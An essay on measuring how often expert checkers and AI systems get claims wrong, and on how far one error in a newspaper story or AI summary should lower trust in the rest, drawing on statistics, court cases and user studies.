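People seldom know their own miss rate. A colleague can measure it by altering some correct claims before the expert reads the text. But if the expert catches 7 of 10 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 35% to 93%, and the corrected error rate in the example could be from 17% to 50%. The correction is worthwhile only with many more than ten planted errors.

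*To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI system that looks for mistakes in published research papers. The system caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes. In 60 other papers, it flagged 316 possible mistakes, and people confirmed 263, or about 4 per paper. If it also caught 60% of the real mistakes, those papers contained about 438, or 7 per paper. This estimate assumes that real mistakes are as easy to catch as planted ones.

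Checking only what a system has flagged reveals its false alarms but not its misses. Fox and colleagues also had their two clinicians judge 13 possible errors that the AI reviewers had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians considered all 13 genuine failures. The researchers attribute the disagreement to their strict standard, which excluded matters such as documentation habits. That explanation is fair, but a hospital using a more ordinary standard would count many more than 618 errors.

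### Errors that two checkers both missed

Two people can check the same text separately and then estimate how many errors they both missed, using a method biologists use to count fish. They don't need to plant any errors in the text.

Suppose two midwives each check every claim in a long report. One finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second midwife caught 8 of the 12 errors the first one found, so her catch rate is about two thirds. If her 10 errors are two thirds of the total, the total is 15. Together they found 14, which leaves one that both missed. In general, if the checkers find a and b errors, with m in common, the estimated total is a × b / m.

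The estimated total depends on how many errors both checkers find. In the *CARE* study of medical summaries, two clinicians marked 14 sentences between them and agreed on 4. If each clinician marked half of the other 10, each marked 9 in all, and the formula gives 9 × 9 / 4, or about 20 errors, 6 of which both missed. But if those 10 were false alarms, there may have been only 4 errors. Checkers have to settle their disagreements before using the formula, because it treats anything marked by only one checker as an error the other missed.

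They also have to find errors independently. Working separately doesn't guarantee this, because an error that is hard for one expert to see is usually hard for the other as well. For example, the emergency department trial had 44 errors, of which 22 were additions and 22 were wrong abbreviations. If two doctors each caught 18 of the additions and 6 of the wrong abbreviations, each would find 24 errors, and by chance they would share about 16. The formula would then give a total of about 35. The doctors would think they had missed 3 or 4 errors between them, when they had missed 12.

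Applying the formula separately to each kind of error gives the right total in this example, but the doctors would both find only one or two of the wrong abbreviations, too few for a reliable estimate. Experts with different backgrounds can cause the opposite problem, an estimate that is too high. A midwife and an accountant, for example, would find different errors, so there would be little overlap between them.

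### A few expert checks and many automated ones

A language model can check 10,000 claims while an expert checks a few. Its verdicts may be biased, but the expert can measure the bias on a random sample and subtract it from the overall result. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference:

corrected rate = automated rate for all claims + (expert rate − automated rate in the sample)

Suppose the model marks 12% of 10,000 claims as wrong. An expert checks a random sample of 200 of the 10,000 and finds that 15% are wrong, while the model had marked 11% of the same 200. The model's rate was 4 points too low in the sample, so the corrected rate for all 10,000 claims is 16%.

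The automated checks help more when the model and the expert agree more often about individual claims. The expert's 200 checks alone would give an estimated error rate of 15%, with a margin of about 5 points. If the model had missed 14 of the 30 errors the expert found and raised 6 false alarms, the combined estimate would have a margin of 4.4 points, which is only slightly smaller. If it had missed 8 and raised no false alarms, the margin would be 2.8 points.

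A newer version, PPI++, multiplies the automated part by a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 ignores the model, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. The weight comes from the data and is meant to make the estimate as precise as possible, but Choi and colleagues note that it becomes uncertain when there are few expert checks.

They also tested whether automated judges reduce human work when researchers use the Rogan-Gladen correction. Eight models judged one another's answers, which made 56 pairs of judge and judged model. Even with unlimited automated checks, only 6 of the 56 pairs would have needed fewer human checks than a plain random sample on a set of text questions, and none would have on a set of questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have taken four times as many human checks as doing without it. GPT-5.5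 was right about 80% of the time, so a judge that approved every answer would have scored nearly as well as Claude Sonnet 5.

Prediction-powered inference can also give badly wrong estimates when the expert's sample differs from the rest. For example, a model might catch 70% of errors and raise false alarms on 5% of correct claims. An expert measures its bias on short summaries, where 5% of claims are wrong. The model marks 8.25% of claims as wrong there, which is 3.25 points too high. A company then subtracts 3.25 points from the model's rate for long summaries, where 30% of claims are wrong and the model marks 24.5%. The corrected rate is about 21%, which is further from the true 30% than the original 24.5%.

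The Rogan-Gladen formula would give exactly 30% here, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found a similar trade-off with another way of calibrating automated ratings. Its method made better use of a small sample, but was off by up to 14 points when the mix of right and wrong answers in the sample differed from that in the test. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed within 1 point on average. But the formula works only if the model is equally good at spotting errors in both kinds of summary, so it will also fail if long summaries contain subtler errors. The safest solution is for the expert to draw the sample from the summaries the company wants to know about.

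### One expert with an hour

Most readers have neither a second checker nor 200 spare claims to check. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* notes that double-checking can use up the hours an AI tool saves. For a summary of about 40 claims that matters enough to justify an hour, a reasonable plan would be:

1. Before reading the summary, take five minutes to write down the main facts and anything a good summary would have to mention. A misleading summary can distort the memory of someone who reads it first.
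2. Spend ten minutes numbering the claims, and mark up to four that the main conclusion depends on.
3. Check the marked claims, then use a random number generator to pick eight of the others. Allow three minutes for each of the 12, and look up even the familiar ones. Record any that remain unsettled, without replacing them.
4. Spend six minutes on omissions. Compare the summary with the notes from the first step, and read a few random passages of the source document if there is one.
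5. Use the last three minutes to work out the error rate, weighting the two groups by size and counting unsettled claims both ways.

An error in one of the marked claims may be reason enough to reject the summary, whatever the overall error rate. The eight random checks are mainly useful for detecting a high error rate among the other claims. If a fifth of those claims are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error is over 80%. If only one in 20 is wrong, the chance is just over a third. Showing with 95% confidence that a system gets fewer than 5% of its claims wrong would take about 60 random checks with no errors. That would take three hours at the same pace, and longer if the claims come from only a few summaries.

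## How far should an error lower trust in the rest, and how far does it?

Michael Crichton (2002) described Gell-Mann amnesia in a speech. In his example, a physicist such as Murray Gell-Mann sees that a newspaper article about physics is badly wrong, then turns the page and believes the report about Palestine. Crichton had once discussed the effect with Gell-Mann, and admitted using the physicist's famous name to make it sound more important.

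Few readers can check a newspaper's foreign coverage. An article about their own field may be the only direct evidence they ever get of how well the newspaper's journalists and editors work, so they need a reason to ignore it. The "wet streets cause rain" stories Crichton described also contain a worse error than a wrong date. They reverse cause and effect, so they get the broad story wrong as well as the details.

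But he went further and concluded that the rest of the newspaper is almost certainly not worth reading. He noted that people soon discount everything a habitual liar tells them, and he cited the legal maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, or "false in one thing, false in everything", but both comparisons concern dishonesty. He gave no figures for how often newspapers err, and had opened the speech by promising "bald assertions" without facts, to mock the pundits he was attacking.

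### What courts make of the maxim

Courts have narrowed the maxim considerably. In *State v. Henderson*, a Minnesota case from 1898, a trial judge had told jurors that they could disregard everything from a witness who testified falsely on any matter. The appeal court ruled that jurors may do so only if the witness lied about something material, and that even then they should keep whatever other credible evidence confirms. An Alabama court gave the reason in *Bouie v. State* (1915): a witness's deliberate lie, unlike an honest mistake, is "an index to his whole character".

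Bea (2013), in *Li v. Holder*, made the best modern case for the maxim. Enying Li, seeking asylum in the United States, claimed that the Chinese authorities had arrested her for attending a home church and, separately, that she had been forced to have an abortion. She contradicted herself about when she got her passport and why she had not been baptised. Neither point concerned the abortion, but the federal appeals court let the immigration authorities disbelieve that claim too, because the same person had testified to both. One of the three judges dissented, objecting that doubts about one claim should not carry over to another. Even the majority treated the maxim as optional for a court.

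Posner (2007), in *Kadia v. Gonzales*, called the maxim "discredited". Henry Kadia, who had fled Cameroon, gave 8 January 2000 as the date of one arrest in his testimony and 28 January in his written statement. Posner thought this an innocent slip about an event years in the past, and wrote that few trials would finish if every such slip disqualified a witness. But he also wrote that some small slips "show that the witness is a liar or his memory completely unreliable", even when they concern a side issue.

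Kadia's case also includes a small error that the immigration judge misread. A supporting affidavit and Kadia's own statement both had "die heart" for "diehard", so the judge suspected him of forging the affidavit. Two documents that share a rare mistake probably have the same author, but Posner found that this spelling is common in Cameroon. Two honest Cameroonians could easily both have used it, so the coincidence was almost no evidence of forgery.

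A summary that gives the wrong number of beds is usually more like a mistaken witness than a lying one. But the reasoning behind the maxim applies whenever one cause affects many statements, whether that cause is dishonesty, the completely unreliable memory Posner describes, or an AI system's habit of guessing whenever it lacks a fact. The exception in *Henderson* also applies. If the midwife can confirm a claim from the hospital's accounts, the error about the beds gives her no reason to doubt that claim.

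### Harsh experts and uneven writers

In the blog post *Is the Gell-Mann effect overrated?*, a mathematician who works in biomedical research questions whether newspaper articles are as bad as experts think. The mathematician has found leading newspapers' coverage of both fields accurate, and suspects that experts enjoy catching journalists out and use small mistakes to claim that the writer has misunderstood the whole subject.

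The post's best example is a scientist who complained about headlines such as "Thank Neanderthals if you are an early riser!" He had found that some gene variants inherited from Neanderthals make people more likely to wake early, but they explain only a little of the variation between people, so his complaint about emphasis was fair. However, his own talk was titled "Are neanderthals keeping me up at night?", which suggests the opposite of his finding.

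A 2012 study of news reports on 41 clinical trials found "spin" in 21 of the reports, but it was mostly the same spin as in the scientists' press releases and abstracts. A reader who catches an error of that kind learns more about press releases than about the newspaper's coverage of unrelated subjects, such as Palestine.

The post describes one person's experience of two fields and leaves out politics and lesser newspapers. Its author, who has a close relative in journalism, concedes that none of the studies directly tests whether experts overreact. An AI researcher replied that popular articles about AI are horribly misleading. Another reader listed many grievances against the press, including that newspapers had changed the fonts in a leaked memo to make its writer look unhinged. Somebody checked an archived copy and found only awkward formatting, and the reader apologised. By Crichton's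 standard, we should ignore the rest of that reader's list because of this one error, which seems unfair.

I find the post convincing about overemphasis and similar complaints, nearly all of which the San Jose reporters also rejected when their sources raised them. I find it much less convincing about reversed causes or invented facts.

A different objection is that the physics article, though bad, isn't evidence about the reporting on Palestine. In *Gell-Mann amnesia and its opposite*, Cook describes a podcast that got its statistics mostly right, which raised his estimate of its accuracy on other matters. One of his readers replied that a journalist who confuses the mean with the median may still report an event well, and that brilliant scientists have held foolish political opinions. Another recalled that playwrights such as David Mamet put accurate technical details early in a play to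 win the audience's confidence. This works even though knowledge of one subject doesn't imply knowledge of another.

The accuracy of one part is evidence about the accuracy of the rest only to the extent that the same process produced both. The physics article and the report on Palestine probably have different writers but share an employer, its deadlines and some of its editors. Accuracy can vary within a summary even when one language model writes every sentence, which seems to connect the parts more closely. The model may have an excellent document for one paragraph and only its training to draw on for the next, and its accuracy can differ by subject.

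### A careful system or a careless one

Suppose every system is either careful, getting 2% of claims wrong, or careless, getting 15% wrong. The midwife thinks there is an 80% chance that hers is careful. Before she checks anything, she should expect 4.6% of its claims to be wrong (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 15%).

She then checks ten claims and finds one error. If errors are independent, the chance of exactly one error in ten is 10 × p × (1 − p)⁹, where p is the system's error rate. This is 16.7% for a careful system and 34.7% for a careless one. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, weights each figure by how likely that kind of system was to begin with:

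- careful: 0.8 × 0.167 = 0.1334
- careless: 0.2 × 0.347 = 0.0695

The chance that the system is careless is now 0.0695 / (0.1334 + 0.0695), or about 34%, up from 20%. The expected error rate for the claims she hasn't checked rises from 4.6% to about 6.5%.

The chance of exactly two errors in ten claims is 45 × p² × (1 − p)⁸, because there are 45 ways to choose which two are wrong. This is 1.5% for a careful system and 27.6% for a careless one. The same steps give an 82% chance that the system is careless and an expected error rate of 12.6%. Of the 30 claims she can't judge, she should expect about four to be wrong, up from one or two before the check, which is a large increase but far short of "false in everything".

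The second error matters more than the first because the correct claims count as well. Each wrong claim multiplies the odds that the system is careless by 0.15 / 0.02, or 7.5, and each correct claim multiplies them by 0.85 / 0.98, or about 0.87. It takes roughly 14 correct claims to offset one error, so when she finds a single mistake, the nine correct claims offset most of its effect.

The result also depends on how suspicious she was at the start:

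| Chance of a careless system before checking | Expected error rate before checking | After no errors in ten | After one error | After two errors | On another subject, after two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 2.7% | 6.5% | 12.6% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 4.5% | 10.8% | 14.3% | 11.4% |

The last column assumes an even chance that the system's quality carries over to the other subject. If it doesn't, she has learned nothing about whether the system is careful or careless there, so she returns to her original estimate. For the middle row, this gives 0.5 × 12.6% + 0.5 × 4.6%, or 8.6%.

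Crichton and his critics disagree mainly about that even chance that quality carries over from one subject to another. If it always carried over, the two errors would put the estimate for the other subject at 12.6% as well. If it never did, the estimate would stay at 4.6%, and a reader could reasonably forget the errors after turning the page. I can't see a good argument for either extreme, in newspapers or in AI.

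The two kinds of system are a simplification, and changing their assumed error rates can have odd effects. If careless systems got 30% of claims wrong instead of 15%, the midwife would start from an expected error rate of 7.6%. Finding one error in ten claims would then lower it to 6.3%, because a careless system would usually make more than one. Finding two would raise it to 24%.

Past experience can replace the guess about careful and careless systems. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* describes a common method that treats a prior belief as a number of imagined earlier checks. Suppose the midwife had already checked 20 claims from this system and found one wrong, an error rate of 5%. After two errors in ten new checks, her estimated error rate would be 3 in 30, or 10%. If she had instead found 5 errors in 100 earlier claims, she would also have started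 at 5%, but her new estimate would be 7 in 110, or 6.4%, because the ten new checks would be a smaller share of the total.

All these figures assume her verdicts are correct. If she is quick to find fault, and marks 5% of correct claims as wrong while catching 70% of real errors, then marking two of ten claims as wrong should raise her estimate only from 4.6% to about 7.1%. Her estimate should also rise to only about 7% if both errors came from one outdated page, because the two would count as one mistake in nine separate checks.

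Whether this should change what she does depends on the stakes. Under a rule Vafa and colleagues use, if relying on a false claim does nine times as much harm as relying on a true one does good, a person should rely on a claim only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right. An unchecked claim in the summary has a 93.5% chance of being right after one error, which is high enough, but an 87.4% chance after two, which is too low. On another subject, where the chance is 91.4%, she could still rely on the system, but only just.

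### Which errors are most telling?

The calculation treats all errors alike, but some are much better evidence of a careless system than others. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often careless systems make the particular mistake compared with careful ones.

Suppose a careless system invents a source in 10% of its summaries and a careful one in 0.5%, a ratio of 20, while misspellings turn up in 6% of careless summaries and 4% of careful ones, a ratio of 1.5. I made up all four percentages. The midwife starts with odds of 1 to 4 that her system is careless. Finding an invented source changes the odds to 5 to 1 and raises the expected error rate from 4.6% to 12.8%, slightly higher than finding two wrong claims in ten would raise it. Finding a misspelling raises it only to 5.5%.

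An invented source is a strong reason to distrust the rest of a summary, because it is hard to explain as an honest misreading. A wrong number of beds might come from an old web page, a copying error or a changed definition. But a system that makes up a health ministry report has produced the appearance of evidence without having any, and it could do the same for any other sentence. Before drawing that conclusion, the midwife should make sure that the report doesn't exist. A dead link isn't enough, because websites move their pages.

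How much harm an error does has little to do with how far it should lower trust in the rest of a summary. A wrong diagnosis copied from a doctor's notes could kill someone, but it shows little about the system that copied it. An invented reference for a statement that everybody accepts may harm no one, yet it is a good reason to check all the other references. Crichton told a similar story about a doctor he met on a plane. The doctor had got talking to another man in an airport lounge, and they had discovered that they worked on separate teams of the same two-year drug trial. The teams were never supposed to meet, and every result depended on that rule, so the doctor feared that regulators would throw out the trial even though nobody had found a wrong number.

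Porlezza and colleagues cite a 1999 study by the American newspaper industry, which concluded that each misspelled word erodes public confidence in a newspaper. Readers have some reason to react this way, because an editor who misses a misspelling may also miss a wrong figure. The same reasoning works badly for AI text. Language models spell well whether or not they have the facts right, so correct spelling is no reason to trust the facts.

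### How newspaper sources reacted

The newspaper surveys are a good test of Crichton's amnesia, since many of the sources surveyed had just found mistakes in a story about something they knew first-hand. Porlezza and colleagues asked them to rate the newspaper on six qualities, such as fairness and accuracy. The average rating was 5.1 out of 7 in the United States and 5.5 in Switzerland. Most of the Swiss sources and just over a third of the American ones said they would be "eager" to help the newspaper again, and no more than 3% in either country were reluctant.

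These averages include sources who found no errors, so they overstate how forgiving the others were. The correlations between errors and ratings are more useful:

| | Credibility of the story | Credibility of the newspaper | Willingness to be a source again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of errors, United States | −0.58 | −0.33 | −0.25 |
| Number of errors, Switzerland | −0.31 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
| Average severity, United States | −0.54 | −0.36 | −0.27 |
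| Average severity, Switzerland | −0.42 | −0.39 | −0.17 |

With complete amnesia, the middle column would be close to zero. American sources who found more errors thought less of the newspaper, but the link was weaker than for the story itself. The number of errors accounted for about 34% of the variation in how credible they found the story and 11% of the variation for the newspaper (the squared correlations). This is roughly sensible, because someone who has read a newspaper for years has a lot of other evidence about it, and one story shouldn't count for much. In Switzerland, severe errors were linked to distrust of the newspaper almost as strongly as to distrust of the story.

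The correlations don't show what caused what. A source who already disliked the newspaper may have read the story looking for faults. The correlations also can't show whether trust fell by the right amount, because nobody asked the sources how many errors they expected in the next story.

The wider public doesn't seem to have forgotten either. In a 2009 Pew Research Center survey, 63% of Americans said news stories are often inaccurate, and 29% said news organisations generally get the facts straight. Perhaps readers do believe the next page while they are reading it, and remember their doubts when surveyed.

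### Experiments with algorithms and AI

Psychologists have found people who react in the opposite way to Crichton's readers. People who see even a small mistake by a simple forecasting program tend to stop using it, and they judge it more harshly than they would a human adviser. They may abandon the program even when it is better than the alternative. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion in the best-known study of it, published in 2015. Other researchers have found people who prefer a program's advice to a person's, so aversion isn't a general law.

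Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, looked for such reactions to generative AI. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and failing on one, three or five of them. Participants could then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

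If the tool had kept performing as it did in the demonstration, each attempt would have been worth $0.45, $0.35 or $0.25. Its value fell by 20 cents between the best and worst conditions, but bids fell by only 6 cents. People bid far too little for the good tool and about the right amount for the bad one. Some of that caution makes sense, because they had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted their own ability. The experiment can't settle much about algorithm aversion, though, because every participant saw at least one failure, so the effect of the first failure on bids is unknown.

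The slow response fits the results of *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. In that experiment, 240 people used a simulated AI assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures, and its accuracy was fixed at a different level for each task. As they saw it succeed and fail, they revised their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule would require. Their opinions also carried over to the next task. People whose estimates were 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with estimates 3 to 4 points higher, though part of this may be that some people are more optimistic about AI whatever the task.

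We can apply both habits to the midwife's two errors, although the experiment involved quite different tasks. Bayes' rule raises her estimate by 8 points, from 4.6% to 12.6%. A typical participant would raise it half as much, to 8.6%, and would apply 30% to 40% of that rise to another subject, bringing the estimate there to about 6%. The calculation that assumed an even chance of a fresh draw gave 8.6% for the other subject. On these figures, people underreact to errors, as Crichton thought, but still take them into account when judging another subject.

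Other studies suggest that people generalise more freely. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI agent's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In another experiment, people who watched one AI behave harmfully came to distrust all AI systems more, and they generalised less from one human to others.

Wrong answers affect people's expectations more often than right ones. Vafa and colleagues estimated from the 18,972 judgements they collected that people who see a model answer one question would change their expectation for another, randomly chosen question 46% of the time if the answer was wrong and 32% if it was right. Some imbalance is reasonable because, when errors are rare, each one carries more information than a correct answer, as the 7.5 and 0.87 in the midwife's calculation show.

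People use human standards to judge how much an error reveals about the rest of an AI's work. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Participants assumed the two were related, so they lowered their expectations more when ChatGPT failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one. This would have been right for a pupil but was wrong for this model.

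Dreyfuss and Raux then tested a real chatbot that gives advice to parents. It sometimes misunderstood a question and gave a useless answer. If a parent asked which car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install one, or recommend a brand of baby food. A person could more easily make the first mistake. The researchers showed about 900 parents and expectant parents real errors of one kind or the other, matched so that other parents had rated both kinds equally useless. The stranger errors reduced people's estimates of the chatbot's accuracy by 80% more than the other errors did, and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen strange errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. Few in either group went on to use the chatbot (1.3% and 3.3%, or about 6 people and 15).

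The parents were too harsh in this case, because most of the chatbot's answers were highly useful. But I think strange errors have some value as evidence. An answer about baby food to a question about car seats suggests that the system matches questions to answers by surface similarity, and a user can watch for that. It isn't good evidence that the system is bad at everything.

Anthis and colleagues expected a similar result but mostly didn't find one. People who saw the tool fail at simple diagrams bid $0.23 on average, and those who saw it fail at complex ones bid $0.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seeing it fail at simple diagrams did lower people's ratings of how useful AI is, so the effect may be stronger on opinions than on what people will pay.

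A human-like design seems to make the problem worse. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people assign tasks to either a person or an AI that outperformed the person only on hard tasks. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up giving it every task, compared with 15% when it was a plain "black box".

### What users of chatbots report

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, a 2025 study of users' reactions to made-up answers, found that 49% reported no change in their trust, 20% a small loss and 31% a large one. Some of those who lost the most hadn't known that chatbots make things up. One wrote, "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure." That reaction is close to *falsus in omnibus*, but it isn't irrational in someone who has just learned that such errors exist, and who therefore has more to revise than a person who already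 expected them.

Users also seem to see hallucinations as a stronger reason for distrust than ordinary factual errors. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how people respond to chatbots' apologies, sorted users' comments on different kinds of error. About 17.5% expressed distrust after a hallucination and 9.2% after a factual error. After a hallucination, another 20% said their trust would depend on how the chatbot did in future.

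People can trust AI less without using it less. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) reports on interviews with 20 people who get news from AI. All of them preferred it to going directly to a publisher, although they knew its answers were imperfect. They used chatbots to get a quick idea of a subject and still turned to established outlets when the stakes were high. For a low-stakes question, the convenience may justify an error rate of 5% or 10%, so their continued use of chatbots is not necessarily amnesia.

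Their way of deciding which answers to believe is harder to defend. Several looked for names such as CNN or the *New York Times* in the citations, often without clicking through, and some said that if they could trust CNN, they could trust the AI's answer. That follows only if the answer matches the CNN article, and in the EBU's study 31% of answers had significant sourcing problems.
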